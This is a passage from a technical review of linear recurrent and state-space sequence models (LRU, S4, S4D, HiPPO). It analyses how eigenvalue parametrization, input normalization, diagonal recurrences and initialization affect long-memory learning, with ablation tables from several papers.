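The LRU paper appeared a year before the analysis by Zucchet and Orvieto. The LRU's designers wanted to know which parts of S4 an ordinary recurrent network lacked. They removed the tanh from the recurrence and then made a series of further changes. They trained each version with AdamW, a variant of Adam, using a lower learning rate for the recurrent parameters.

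The table shows average test accuracy over three runs. In sCIFAR, the network classifies colour images fed to it one pixel at a time. In Pathfinder, it classifies images by whether a line connects two points. Path-X is the same task with larger images.

| Recurrence | sCIFAR | ListOps | Pathfinder | Path-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 72.2 | 50.4 | chance | chance |
| Diagonal, real and imaginary parts | 86.5 | 58.8 | chance | chance |
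| Magnitude exp(−ν) and angle θ | 85.4 | 60.5 | 65.4 | chance |
| Magnitude exp(−exp(ω)) | 87.2 | 59.4 | 93.5 | chance |
| Eigenvalues start on a ring | 88.1 | 59.4 | 94.4 | chance |
| Input factor γ (the LRU) | 89.0 | 60.2 | 95.1 | 94.2 |

Making the recurrence diagonal brought the largest gains on the first two tasks. The exponential form exp(−ν+iθ) then separated magnitude from angle, which makes training with Adam easier, and raised Pathfinder accuracy above chance. The standard error of 9 points on that accuracy suggests that the three runs differed widely. The second exponential raised Pathfinder accuracy to 93.5%. It keeps the magnitude of every eigenvalue below 1 and also makes steps finer near 1, so the experiment does not separate the two effects.

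Orvieto and colleagues first spread the initial eigenvalues uniformly over the unit disc, where only 2% have a magnitude above 0.99. They then drew them uniformly from a ring between radii r_min and r_max. The ring sets how long the memories are when training starts. For Pathfinder, the best ring without the input normalization γ was 0.9 to 0.999.

A ring near the unit circle enlarges the state. They proved that, for white-noise or constant input and uniformly distributed angles, the recurrence multiplies the expected squared size of its input by

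ln[(1−r_min²)/(1−r_max²)] / (r_max²−r_min²).

For white-noise input, the recurrence multiplies the expected squared magnitude of its input by about 24 when the eigenvalues are drawn uniformly from the Pathfinder ring, and by about 1,280 for the ring used on Path-X, where eigenvalue magnitudes run from 0.999 to 0.9999. In practice, the training loss at initialization blew up as the ring moved toward the unit circle, so the LRU scales the input to each hidden unit by a factor γ. It initializes γ to √(1−|λ|²), where λ is the unit's eigenvalue, and then trains log γ as a separate parameter. Recomputing γ from λ at every training step worked about as well.

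A more controlled experiment on sCIFAR varied the outer radius of the ring while keeping the inner radius at 0.9:

| Outer radius | exp(−ν) | exp(−exp(ω)) | exp(−exp(ω)) and γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 88.3 |
| 0.99 | 81.9 | 88.1 | 89.0 |
| 0.999 | 84.8 | 87.5 | 89.0 |

Longer initial memories reduced accuracy by 3 to 6 points without the second exponential, but slightly improved it with both remedies. All runs used the learning rate that worked best for the stable version on the full disc, so separate tuning might have narrowed the gaps.

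Path-X required both γ and a restricted range of initial angles. Without γ, the loss started high and soon plateaued, with training and test accuracy both at chance. With γ alone, training accuracy rose but test accuracy did not. Also restricting the initial angles to between 0 and π/10 brought test accuracy to 94.2%, compared with 97.5% for S4D and 96.0% for S5 in the same setup.

Orvieto and colleagues attribute the effect of the angles to what each mode averages. A mode with an angle near π oscillates about 8,000 times over 16,384 steps, so it responds to local patterns in the pixels. Modes with small angles respond more to global features. They observed that the model cannot recover from a poor choice of initial angles, as one would expect if the loss is nearly flat far from the correct angles.

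Restricting the angles also weakens the guarantee for γ. The formula for the ring holds for constant input only because uniformly distributed angles make most modes oscillate, which cancels much of the input. If all angles are between 0 and π/10, a constant input produces a second moment about ten times as large.

### Tolerance in the trained variable

The LRU experiments concern training, but the choice of trained variable also affects the curse of memory, which limits what the models can approximate. In *StableSSM*, Wang and Li (2024) first extended the inverse theorem for nonlinear recurrent networks to state-space models. If state-space models must tolerate weight changes of a fixed size, they also can approximate only targets with exponentially fading memory. With several layers, the bound on the memory gains a polynomial factor in t but still decays exponentially, so placing nonlinearities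 between the layers does not remove the limit.

They then defined a class of parametrizations that does. In continuous time, a mode decays as e^(f(w)t), where w is the trained variable and f(w) is negative, so its time constant is 1/|f(w)|. Their definition integrates the difference between two such exponentials over time, which gives the difference between their time constants. A parametrization is *stable* if changing w by at most β changes the time constant by at most a fraction g(β) of itself, where g is continuous, g(0) = 0, and the same g holds for every w.

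For f(w) = −e^w, this fraction is e^β − 1 regardless of how long the memory is. Softplus also qualifies. Training the decay rate directly does not, because a fixed change can make a slow mode unstable.

Wang and Li proved that with a stable parametrization, any approximation of a linear target by linear recurrences tolerates small changes in w, even if the target's memory fades as a power law. The proof covers changes to the recurrent weights only, and a remark extends it to certain nonlinear targets. The reparametrization makes a fixed error in w correspond to a smaller error in λ for longer memories. The models still represent the same functions, and their eigenvalues have to be just as precise.

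To choose among stable parametrizations, Wang and Li derived a bound on the gradient. In discrete time, with λ = f(w), it is

|∂L/∂w| ≤ C·|f′(w)| / (1−f(w))²

where C does not depend on the parametrization. The factor 1/(1−λ)² is the sensitivity to λ under a constant input, so this bound describes a worst case, whereas Zucchet and Orvieto average over random inputs. It also includes no γ. With the double exponential, the bound therefore still grows in proportion to the time constant.

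Wang and Li require the gradient to be at most proportional to the size of the weight, since all modes share a learning rate. Setting the bound equal to a multiple of w and solving for f gives λ = f(w) = 1 − 1/(aw² + b). They choose a = 1 and b = 0.5, which makes the time constant roughly w². An eigenvalue of 0.99 corresponds to w ≈ 10, and one of 0.999 to w ≈ 32.

The criterion for calling this parametrization the "best" one, the ratio of gradient to weight, is somewhat arbitrary. Adding 10 to w and subtracting it again inside f changes the ratio but leaves every gradient step unchanged. With f(w) = −e^w, the ratio can become infinite at w = 0, even though the time constant there is 1 and training works normally.

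The experiments show that the favoured parametrization tolerates large learning rates better, but not that it produces better models. On a synthetic target with memory 1/(t+1)^1.1, the parametrizations reached similar training losses, although the favoured one had the smallest gradient-to-weight ratio. In language models trained on WikiText-103, it remained more stable than the exponential parametrization at large learning rates.

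On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the test losses were:

| Learning rate | Direct | Softplus | Exponential | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 2.303 | 0.094 | 0.093 | 0.092 |
| 0.005 | diverged | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| 0.05 | diverged | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.089 |
| 5 | diverged | diverged | diverged | 199 |

A network that assigns equal probability to all ten digits has a loss of 2.303, so the network learned nothing when λ was trained directly, even when training did not diverge. The favoured parametrization has a clear advantage at a learning rate of 0.05, but all three stable parametrizations do best at 0.005, where they barely differ. Wang and Li also treat the run at a learning rate of 5 as evidence for the favoured parametrization, although its loss of 199 is far worse than that of assigning equal probabilities.

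On CIFAR10, a set of small colour images, the exponential had the lowest loss overall, 0.867 against 0.870. On the Long Range Arena, the favoured parametrization averaged 86.5% and S4's exponential averaged 86.1%, but the exponential was slightly ahead on Path-X. The S4 results match the published ones on most tasks, so they may not come from a new run under the same conditions.

### Eigenvalues that start slightly above 1

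*Linear Recurrent Unit with Semantic Modulation for Image Super-Resolution* (2026) still uses the LRU's exponential parametrization and the normalization γ = √(1−|λ|²) in a network that sharpens images, but testing them is not its purpose.

*Revisiting Glorot Initialization for Long-Range Linear Recurrences* (Bar, Seleznova and colleagues, 2025) tests the initial eigenvalues. Glorot initialization draws the entries of an n×n matrix independently with variance 1/n. As n grows, the eigenvalues fill the unit disc uniformly, which is why Orvieto and colleagues started from that distribution. But at any finite width, the largest eigenvalue tends to lie slightly outside the disc, by order 1/√n up to a logarithmic factor.

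For a real matrix with n = 500, their formula gives an expected largest eigenvalue magnitude of about 1.016. A mode with an eigenvalue of this magnitude grows by a factor of several million over 1,000 steps. They proved that for complex matrices, sequences of length around √n are enough for the growth to begin. At n = 500, multiplying by the matrix 100 times increases the expected squared size of an input by a factor of at least 130. The usual analysis doesn't capture this growth because it lets the width go to infinity while keeping the sequence length fixed.

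The proposed remedy is to divide the matrix by a number slightly above 1 that depends on n. For large n, this raises the probability that all eigenvalues are inside the unit circle from at most 0.61 for real matrices, or 0.37 for complex ones, to about 0.86.

Bar and colleagues compared this with standard Glorot initialization and with a version that halves the variance:

| Recurrence | Initialization | sCIFAR | IMDB | ListOps |
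|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Glorot | failed | failed | failed |
| Dense | Half variance | 76.4 | 88.7 | 46.2 |
| Dense | Rescaled | 81.5 | 87.6 | 47.5 |
| Diagonal | Glorot | failed | failed | failed |
| Diagonal | Half variance | 71.6 | 86.7 | 49.0 |
| Diagonal | Uniform | 81.5 | 86.3 | 48.9 |
| Diagonal | Rescaled | 79.5 | 87.3 | 49.5 |

Halving the variance reduces the largest magnitude to about 0.71, a time constant of less than three steps. This lowered the sCIFAR score by 5 to 10 points. On IMDB, a set of film reviews of up to 8,000 tokens, it produced the best result, so long memory seems to matter little at the start of training on this task, despite the long inputs.

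The results support the objection to dense Glorot matrices more than any objection to the LRU. Uniform sampling, which keeps every eigenvalue inside the disc, trained without trouble and did best among the diagonal models on sCIFAR. The total failure of dense Glorot matrices also conflicts with the LRU paper, where such a network reached 72.2% on sCIFAR and 50.4% on ListOps. Differences in width, normalization layers or learning rates might explain the discrepancy. Bar and colleagues did not include Path-X, the task on which γ and the restricted angles raised accuracy from chance to 94.2%.

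## Why diagonal recurrences are easier to optimize

Replacing the dense recurrent matrix with a diagonal one produced the largest gain on sCIFAR during the LRU's design. A dense linear layer can compute everything a diagonal one can, so this advantage must come from training.

### A teacher with ten hidden units

Zucchet and Orvieto looked for the source of this advantage in a larger version of their teacher-student task. Each teacher was a random linear recurrence with 10 hidden units, one input and one output. They controlled its memory by moving the magnitudes of its eigenvalues close to a chosen value ν₀, which ranged from 0.32 to 0.99. The inputs were independent Gaussian numbers.

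Each student had 64 hidden units, far more than the task requires. One was a dense linear network and the other an LRU, with its input factor γ and exponential parametrization. Zucchet and Orvieto trained both with Adam for 10,000 steps on batches of 128 sequences. Each sequence had 300 time steps, three times the time constant at ν₀ = 0.99. They tuned the learning rate separately for each network and each ν₀, and used 10 random seeds.

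The dense network became worse at reproducing the teacher as ν₀ approached 1. The LRU did not, even though it had only about a tenth as many parameters. Poor memory at initialization does not explain the difference, because when Zucchet and Orvieto initialized the dense network with eigenvalues distributed like the teacher's, it did worse than with an initialization that did not push them towards the unit circle.

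They then turned the dense network into an LRU step by step, with ν₀ fixed at 0.99:

1. They restricted the recurrent matrix to 2×2 blocks along the diagonal, which reduces the 4,096 recurrent weights to 128. Each block can represent one complex eigenvalue and its conjugate.
2. They doubled the number of hidden units to 128, which gives 64 blocks.
3. They replaced the blocks, and their input and output weights, with complex numbers.
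4. They added γ and the exponential parametrization.

Surprisingly, the gap came mainly from the first step, which removes parameters and slightly reduces what the network can represent. 4×4 blocks worked about as well, so the recurrence can consist of small independent groups instead of being strictly diagonal.

Zucchet and Orvieto report only training losses after a fixed number of steps, so their experiment shows which network gradient descent can fit quickly but doesn't test which one generalizes better.

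### Steep directions and single parameters

Their explanation concerns the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues give the curvature in different directions, and its eigenvectors give the directions themselves. A simple loss with two parameters shows why both matter:

L = ½(10,000p² + q²).

The curvature is 10,000 along p and 1 along q. Plain gradient descent is stable only with a learning rate below 0.0002. At 0.0001, it corrects p in one step but reduces q by 0.01% per step, so it takes 10,000 steps to shrink q by a factor of e. A method with a separate step size for each parameter can use 0.0001 for p and 1 for q, and reach the minimum in one step.

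Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, with u = (p+q)/√2 and v = (p−q)/√2. The same loss becomes

L = ½(5,000.5u² + 5,000.5v² + 9,999uv).

The rotation does not change how plain gradient descent performs, but it gives both parameters the same curvature, 5,000.5. The loss is still nearly flat when u and v change by equal and opposite amounts, but neither parameter's step size applies to that combination alone. No pair of step sizes does better than two equal ones, so the method with separate step sizes also needs about 10,000 steps.

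Adam divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. With a squared error, the gradient is the error times the sensitivity, so near a good fit Adam divides by roughly the square root of the curvature. This would reduce the ratio between the two curvatures from 10,000 to 100 in the first version of the loss, but would leave the ratio unchanged in the rotated version. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) reports that, across Hessians of different sizes, Adam performs better the closer the Hessian is to diagonal.

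A dense recurrence is like the rotated loss. The earlier matrix with rows (0.745, 0.245) and (0.245, 0.745) has eigenvalues 0.99 and 0.5. Raising all four entries by δ raises the slow eigenvalue, 0.99, by 2δ and leaves the fast one unchanged. Raising the two diagonal entries by δ and lowering the other two by δ raises the fast eigenvalue by 2δ and leaves the slow one unchanged. With independent inputs, the curvature is about 251,000 in the first direction and 3 in the second. But the state is about equally sensitive to each of the four entries, so Adam gives them all similar step sizes, which have to be small enough for the steep direction. In diagonal form, the two eigenvalues are separate parameters, so Adam can give each its own step size.

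Zucchet and Orvieto compared the Hessians of a dense and a complex diagonal network, each with four hidden units and ν₀ = 0.99. The two Hessians had almost the same eigenvalues, including the very large ones that the curse of memory produces. But the steepest directions involved many parameters in the dense network and only a few in the diagonal one.

They also measured Adam's step sizes by giving the optimizer a gradient of all ones at the end of training. The steps were small overall in the dense network, while in the diagonal network they were small for the sensitive parameters and larger for the others. The advantage of a diagonal recurrence should therefore largely disappear under plain gradient descent, because the loss is just as steep. This prediction is based on the similarity of the Hessians' eigenvalues and was not tested directly, since all the training runs used Adam.

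The LRU's loss still had high curvature, but almost only along the angles of its eigenvalues. Its parametrization does not make the loss less sensitive to them. In a simplified S4 with the step size Δ set to 0.01, the high curvature was along Δ instead of the angles. Δ scales both magnitude and angle. With Δ set to 1, the loss was sensitive to all the recurrent parameters, as in the plain diagonal network.

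### When the coupling returns

A diagonal recurrence does not guarantee a diagonal Hessian. The modes do not influence each other's states, but they all contribute to the same output, so an error in one eigenvalue can partly make up for an error in another. Zucchet and Orvieto derived the size of this effect. With independent inputs, the Hessian entry for two eigenvalues λᵢ and λⱼ at the optimum is

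(1 + λᵢλⱼ) / (1 − λᵢλⱼ)³

times the input and output weights of both modes. Dividing its magnitude by the square root of the two corresponding diagonal entries cancels those weights and gives a coupling between 0 and 1. At 0 the two parameters are separate, and at 1 changes in one can fully cancel changes in the other. If the step sizes compensate perfectly for the curvature of each parameter, a coupling of c still leaves a curvature ratio of (1+c)/(1−c). In the rotated loss above, c is 0.9998 and the ratio is 10,000.

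The table gives the coupling between a real eigenvalue of 0.99 and a second real eigenvalue. The middle column uses a formula that Zucchet and Orvieto fitted to the correlations in Wikipedia text, as encoded by the embedding layer of the language model BERT.

| Second eigenvalue | Independent inputs | Text embeddings | Constant input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 1 |
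| 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1 |

With independent inputs, eigenvalues of 0.99 and 0.98 have a coupling of 0.84, which gives a curvature ratio of 11. This ratio is manageable, but adding a third eigenvalue of 0.985 raises it to nearly 900. Networks with many long memories can therefore lose much of the benefit of a diagonal recurrence.

Complex eigenvalues are easier to separate than real ones because they can differ in angle as well as magnitude. Two modes with magnitude 0.99 have a coupling of 0.36 if their angles differ by 0.02 radians, and less than 0.01 if they differ by 0.1. If the angles of 64 such modes are evenly spaced between 0 and π, neighbouring modes have a coupling of about 0.05, which rises to about 0.5 with 200 modes.

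Zucchet and Orvieto tested this by confining the teacher's eigenvalues to an increasingly narrow range of angles. The diagonal network's Hessian became less diagonal, and the gap between that network and the LRU widened, although both still did far better than the dense network. This may explain why reparametrization mattered more in the original LRU experiments, which used larger networks, than in the ablation with 64 hidden units.

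Reparametrization makes the loss less steep with respect to the magnitudes, including in directions that combine several magnitudes and that Adam cannot separate. It does not remove the coupling, because it multiplies each parameter's sensitivity by a factor that cancels in the definition of c.

Correlated inputs are a more serious limit. Under a constant input, each real mode settles at a fixed value, so the output settles at a single number that many combinations of eigenvalues can produce. Zucchet and Orvieto consider independent inputs a good first approximation to text, because 88% of the variance in the embeddings is uncorrelated from one token to the next. However, the correlation in the remaining 12% decays by only 0.3% per step, and a slow mode accumulates this part. At λ = 0.99, it accounts for about 97% of the second moment of the sensitivity. For slow real modes, the teacher-student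 task therefore favours diagonal networks more than text would, at least in the first layer.

They also fed these embeddings to untrained networks with four blocks of 256 units. In complex diagonal networks, all gradients grew as the eigenvalues approached the unit circle, and those of the recurrent parameters grew fastest. In the LRU, only the gradients for the angles grew. Layer normalization, which rescales the activity within a layer, limited the overall gradient in the diagonal networks, but probably weakened the learning signal for the smallest eigenvalues. These measurements confirm how sensitivity grows in deep networks on real text, but do not test whether the steep directions line up with single parameters or whether training benefits.

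### Optimizers for whole matrices

An optimizer could instead rotate the gradient so that the steep directions of a dense matrix line up with its entries. *MALT* (2026) describes how SOAP does this. SOAP estimates two extra matrices from the gradients of each weight matrix, rotates the gradient into their eigenvectors, applies Adam there and rotates the result back. For the 2×2 matrix above, gradients from the slow mode would have nearly equal entries, and the rotation would recover the two modes. SOAP could then give each eigenvalue its own step size, as in a diagonal network. No rotation can separate the modes completely when the eigenvectors of the recurrent matrix are not orthogonal.

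*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that SOAP needs considerably more memory than AdamW. According to *MALT*, such methods may also respond too late when the curvature changes quickly, which can make training unstable. This is a particular risk in a recurrence because the curvature rises steeply as an eigenvalue approaches 1.

Muon, another recent optimizer, changes each matrix update so that all its singular values are close to 1. As *MALT* points out, rotating the coordinates of the gradient doesn't change the direction of Muon's update, so Muon does not depend on how the steep directions line up with the matrix entries. Muon doesn't help with a list of eigenvalues, though, because a list is a matrix with a single column. Muon would only rescale the overall length of the update, whereas Adam gives each eigenvalue its own step size.

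Battalov, Kramin and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Meets Mamba*, therefore kept AdamW for the recurrent parameters when they tried Muon on a Mamba-2 language model with 130 million parameters. Mamba-2 has one recurrent coefficient per group of channels, and the input adjusts it through Δ. They applied Muon to the large matrices that lead into and out of the recurrence, with these validation losses on the OpenWebText corpus:

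| Matrices trained with Muon | 1 billion tokens | 2.6 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (AdamW only) | 3.418 | 3.181 |
| Input | 3.387 | 3.154 |
| Input and output | 3.347 | 3.153 |
| Output | 3.302 | 3.118 |

Using Muon for the output matrices alone worked best, and it needed only about 58% of the data to match AdamW's final loss at 1 billion tokens. But on a second corpus, FineWeb-Edu, its advantage in loss shrank from 0.083 at 1 billion tokens to 0.017 at 50 billion, and the two models trained on 50 billion tokens were about equally accurate on seven standard tasks. The main comparisons used two random seeds, and the longest used one.

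Better conditioning does not explain these gains. Muon reduced the condition number of the input matrices (the ratio of their largest to their smallest singular value) from about 21 to 5, yet applying it to those matrices helped least at 1 billion tokens. Battalov and colleagues suspect that Muon is poorly suited to the input matrix because the matrix combines five different maps, including the one that computes Δ. Mamba-2 has no dense recurrent matrix, so the experiment does not show whether a matrix optimizer could make a dense recurrence as easy to train as a diagonal one.

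### How a linear recurrence learns a time constant

The Hessian at the optimum describes only the end of training, but several recent analyses follow linear recurrent networks from the start. *Towards a theory of learning dynamics in deep state space models* (2024) derives formulas for how linear state-space models change under gradient descent on a squared loss. Under mild assumptions, it shows how the statistics of the data determine the time to convergence, and it connects the problem to existing theory on deep linear networks without recurrence. In *Learning dynamics in linear recurrent neural networks*, Proca, Dominé and colleagues (2025) broke the data down into singular values and found that networks learn these faster when they are larger and occur later in the sequence. This fits the bias towards recent inputs that vanishing gradients produce.

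The case closest to the teacher-student task is a dense network that learns to integrate white noise with a given decay rate c*. *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports that such a network, starting from small weights, learns in two phases. First, the input and output weights grow along a shared direction that depends on their initial values. Then one eigenvalue of the recurrent matrix separates from the rest and moves to the value the task requires. Vastola and Rajan (2026) summarize and extend these results in *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics*.

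After the first phase, three numbers describe the whole network to a good approximation: the sizes of the input and output weights, and the decay rate c of the selected mode. If N is the product of the two sizes, Vastola and Rajan's formula for the loss, without noise or regularization, reduces to

L = N²/(4c) − N/(c + c*) + 1/(4c*).

At the solution, where N = 1 and c = c*, the second derivative with respect to c is 1/(4c*³). For a time constant of 100 steps, this is 250,000, almost the same as the 251,000 for the one-number recurrence at λ = 0.99. The curse of memory therefore affects even a dense network that has effectively reduced to a single mode.

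In a dense recurrent network of 64 units, the direction associated with the slow eigenvalue generally involves every unit, so changing that eigenvalue means slightly changing all 4,096 recurrent weights. This mixing does not affect the theory's results, because the theory assumes gradient descent with very small steps, which follows the same path in any rotated set of coordinates. Adam's path does depend on the coordinates, so the theory does not explain why diagonal networks train better with Adam.

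Noise in the hidden state can make some coordinates preferable even for gradient descent. Vastola and Rajan showed that weights grow more slowly in noisier directions, so the network tends to store its memory in the least noisy ones. If the noise is strong enough and regularization limits the size of the weights, the network does best by not learning the task.

All these networks learn from inputs that do not depend on their outputs. Ger and Barak (2025) found in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* that training takes a markedly different course for an otherwise identical linear network whose outputs affect its later inputs.

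## Initializing with long memory instead of learning it

Normalization, reparametrization and diagonal recurrences all help gradient descent move an eigenvalue towards 1. A model can also start with eigenvalues close to 1 in magnitude, as the LRU does by drawing them from a ring near the unit circle. S4 takes its initial values from HiPPO.

### Fitting a polynomial to the past

*HiPPO* (Gu, Dao and colleagues, 2020) treats memory as curve fitting. At every time t, the state should hold the N coefficients of the polynomial of degree below N that best fits the input so far. The best fit depends on how much weight each part of the past gets, and the paper works out several weightings, including equal weight on a recent window, exponentially fading weight, and equal weight on the whole history. Differentiating the coefficients with respect to time gives a linear differential equation for the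 state, so the choice of weighting and polynomials fixes the matrices A and B in advance.

For equal weight on the whole history of an input f, the equation is

c′(t) = (1/t) · [ −Ac(t) + Bf(t) ]

where c is the vector of coefficients. Counting rows n and columns k from 0, A has entries √((2n+1)(2k+1)) below the diagonal, n+1 on it and 0 above it, and B has entries √(2n+1).

With one coefficient, this is c′ = (f − c)/t, the equation of a running average. A second coefficient adds a slope:

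c₀′ = (f − c₀)/t, c₁′ = (√3·f − √3·c₀ − 2c₁)/t.

If the input is f(t) = t, the solution is c₀ = t/2 and c₁ = t/(2√3). The fitted line at an earlier time s is c₀ + c₁·√3·(2s/t − 1), which equals s, so the entire history can be recovered from two coefficients. Histories that are not straight lines need more. If the input changes at a rate of at most K, the error of a fit with N coefficients is of order tK/√N.

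The derivative of this state with respect to an old input shrinks only as 1/t. For example, the running average has the discrete form c(k+1) = (1 − 1/k)·c(k) + f(k)/k, so an input at step s enters with weight 1/s. The later factors 1 − 1/k multiply to s/t by step t, which leaves every input, old or new, with weight 1/t. The eigenvalue 1 − 1/k moves closer to 1 as the sequence gets longer, whereas a constant eigenvalue of 0.99 would reduce an input to 10⁻⁴⁴ of its size after 10,000 steps.

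Gu and colleagues put this fixed memory inside a gated recurrent network. On permuted MNIST, which presents the pixels of a handwritten digit one at a time in scrambled order, the network reached 98.3%, compared with 95.1% for an LSTM and 97.2% for the best earlier recurrent model. They also trained models to recognise characters from pen movements and tested them at twice the original sampling rate. The HiPPO network scored 88.8%, against 44.7% for the best of six alternatives. Its memory has no built-in timescale, so stretching the input in time only stretches the coefficients in the same way.

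### What S4 and S4D kept

S4 uses the same matrix, with the minus sign included in A, but drops the factor 1/t so that its eigenvalues stay constant. The original derivation does not cover this case. In *How to Train Your HiPPO*, Gu, Johnson and colleagues (2022) pointed out that this use of the matrix had no known mathematical interpretation and supplied one, in which S4 fits polynomials to an exponentially warped history.

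The warping comes from the change of variable s = ln t. Since t·c′(t) is the derivative of c with respect to s, the HiPPO equation written in terms of s has no factor 1/t, and this is the form S4 uses. An input of age a in S4 therefore corresponds to one at a fraction e^(−a) of the way through HiPPO's history. S4's memory still fades exponentially, because everything more than five time units old falls in the first 0.7% of the interval that the polynomial fits.

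The practical gain was still large. In the S4 paper, Gu and colleagues report that an earlier state-space layer scored 60% on sequential MNIST (the pixels in their normal order) with a random matrix and 98% with the HiPPO matrix. This comparison replaces the whole matrix, so it doesn't show which of the HiPPO matrix's properties matters.

S4D showed that much of the HiPPO matrix is unnecessary. *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models* (Gu, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) followed up an observation by Gupta, who had deleted the matrix's low-rank correction. The full HiPPO matrix is triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, −1, −2, …, −N. Without the correction, every diagonal entry is −1/2 and the other entries are antisymmetric, so all the eigenvalues have a real part of −1/2. For N = 2, the eigenvalues change from −1 and −2 to −0.5 ± 0.87i. Gu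 and colleagues proved that the two systems nevertheless have the same memory functions in the limit of infinitely many states.

Two simpler initializations keep only approximations to the eigenvalues of the remaining part:

- S4D-Lin: aₙ = −1/2 + iπn
- S4D-Inv: aₙ = −1/2 + i·(N/π)·(N/(2n+1) − 1)

Here n runs from 0 to N/2 − 1, and each value of n gives a conjugate pair. With N = 64, the imaginary parts range from 0 to 97 in S4D-Lin and from 0.3 to about 1,280 in S4D-Inv.

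The exact initial values seem to matter little on most tasks. In an ablation in *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025), S4D-Inv reached an accuracy of 88.7% and the HiPPO initialization 88.1%, though HiPPO had the smallest variance between runs. Initialization matters more on Path-X. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (2022), which introduced the S5 model, reports that S4D-Lin reached 96.79% on Path-X in one run and did no better than chance in the others.

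### How the step size sets the time constants

Every mode in S4D-Lin and S4D-Inv starts with a real part of −1/2, so its discrete eigenvalue has magnitude exp(−Δ/2) and its time constant is 2/Δ steps. Modes that share a step size Δ therefore start with equally long memories and differ only in how fast they oscillate.

*Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (2025) also notes that Δ scales the frequencies along with the decay. Mode n of S4D-Lin therefore completes exactly n cycles in one time constant, whatever Δ is, and the modes resemble a Fourier series over a window of 2/Δ steps. Lengthening the window makes the detail coarser.

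A layer gets a range of time constants by running many such systems side by side with different step sizes. *Memory Determines Learning Direction* lists S4 settings that initialize Δ between 0.001 and 0.1 on most tasks, which gives time constants from 20 to 2,000 steps. For Path-X, whose sequences have 16,384 steps, Δ starts between 0.0001 and 0.01, which gives time constants from 200 to 20,000 steps.

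### A readout cannot learn what the state has forgotten

Guan, Kubota and colleagues, who wrote *Memory Determines Learning Direction*, explain why the starting point matters in terms of the *memory function*. This differs from the memory function of a target, which lists the weights of past inputs. Theirs measures how well a linear readout of the current state can reconstruct the input from k steps ago:

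M(k) = 1 − (smallest possible mean squared error) / (variance of the input).

M(k) is 1 if the state preserves the input from k steps ago perfectly and 0 if the state has lost it. For independent inputs, the sum of M(k) over all k is at most N, the number of state variables. The state can therefore remember a few inputs accurately or many inputs poorly.

The one-number recurrence shows the trade-off explicitly. Its memory function, M(k) = (1 − λ²)·λ^(2k), sums to 1 over k whenever |λ| < 1.

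| λ | M(0) | M(10) | M(100) | M(1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.023 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁻⁹³ |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.0027 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.999 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0016 | 0.00027 |

Now suppose the eigenvalues are fixed and gradient descent trains only the readout weights c. The target is the input from k steps ago, and the inputs are independent with variance 1. The gradient of the squared error is

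2·E[ h(t)·(c·h(t) − x(t−k)) ].

The target affects the gradient only through E[h(t)·x(t−k)], which is λ^k for a mode with eigenvalue λ. If every |λ|^k is close to zero, the target contributes almost nothing to the gradient. The gradient can still be nonzero, because its other term shrinks the readout weights. Once these weights reach zero, learning stops with the target missing from the output.

Guan and colleagues derive this for a single layer with random, independent inputs, a squared error and a fixed recurrent matrix, then show that the same matrix of memories governs the gradient when the readout is nonlinear. They conclude that a network should start with the longest possible memory, even if this reduces accuracy, because a memory trace produces a training signal even when it is weak, but not once it is lost.

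With fixed eigenvalues, the result reflects missing information more than a limitation of gradient descent. M(k) is by definition the share of the target's variance that the best possible readout could recover, so no other training method would do better. The gradient matters once the eigenvalues can change, because the slope of the loss with respect to λ also vanishes for a forgotten lag. Guan and colleagues note that training may extend the memory as a side effect of other changes, but that gradient descent does not specifically push toward longer memory.

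The assumptions also make the requirement look stricter than it is in practice. In a stack, the second layer can store inputs that the first has already delayed, so two layers that each reach back 100 steps can together reach back 200. When neighbouring inputs are similar, as pixels usually are, an old input can also be estimated partly from newer ones held in the state.

### Freezing the eigenvalues

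A network that starts with good eigenvalues may not need to train them. If they stay fixed, the output is linear in the readout weights, and the speed of gradient descent depends on how much the modes overlap. *Autocorrelation Matters* (Liu and Li, 2025) analyses this case for white-noise input, real readout weights and an infinitely long sequence. For S4D-Lin, the curvature in the steepest direction is at most about seven times that in the flattest, regardless of the number of modes.

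Real eigenvalues make the problem ill-conditioned. If the modes decay at rates 1, 2, …, N, the curvatures form a matrix with entries 1/(j+k), a version of the ill-conditioned Hilbert matrix. The ratio between its largest and smallest curvature is 38 for two modes and about 1,350 for three, and it grows exponentially with the number of modes. Apart from sign, these rates are the eigenvalues of the full HiPPO matrix, whose off-diagonal entries are evidently essential. A diagonal model that kept the HiPPO eigenvalues would have a readout that is very hard to train, whereas eigenvalues with well-separated imaginary parts avoid this problem.

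Guan and colleagues tested frozen eigenvalues on all six Long Range Arena tasks. They trained S4D six times per setting, using the published S4 hyperparameters. The table gives the worst and best test accuracy over the six runs.

| Task | S4D-Inv, trained | S4D-Inv, frozen | Random, trained | Random, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 58.9–59.4 | 57.0–58.5 | 47.6–55.2 | 47.7–53.5 |
| Text | 83.9–85.3 | 84.6–85.7 | 83.5–85.7 | 81.3–84.5 |
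| Retrieval | 76.0–86.3 | 90.1–90.6 | 89.9–90.3 | 89.6–90.1 |
| Image | 85.9–86.4 | 86.5–87.3 | 81.5–82.0 | 69.8–73.3 |
| Pathfinder | 87.7–91.0 | 88.9–89.9 | 84.6–87.0 | 77.7–82.4 |
| Path-X | 90.3–92.2 | 92.3–93.2 | 84.1–87.7 | 77.3–82.0 |

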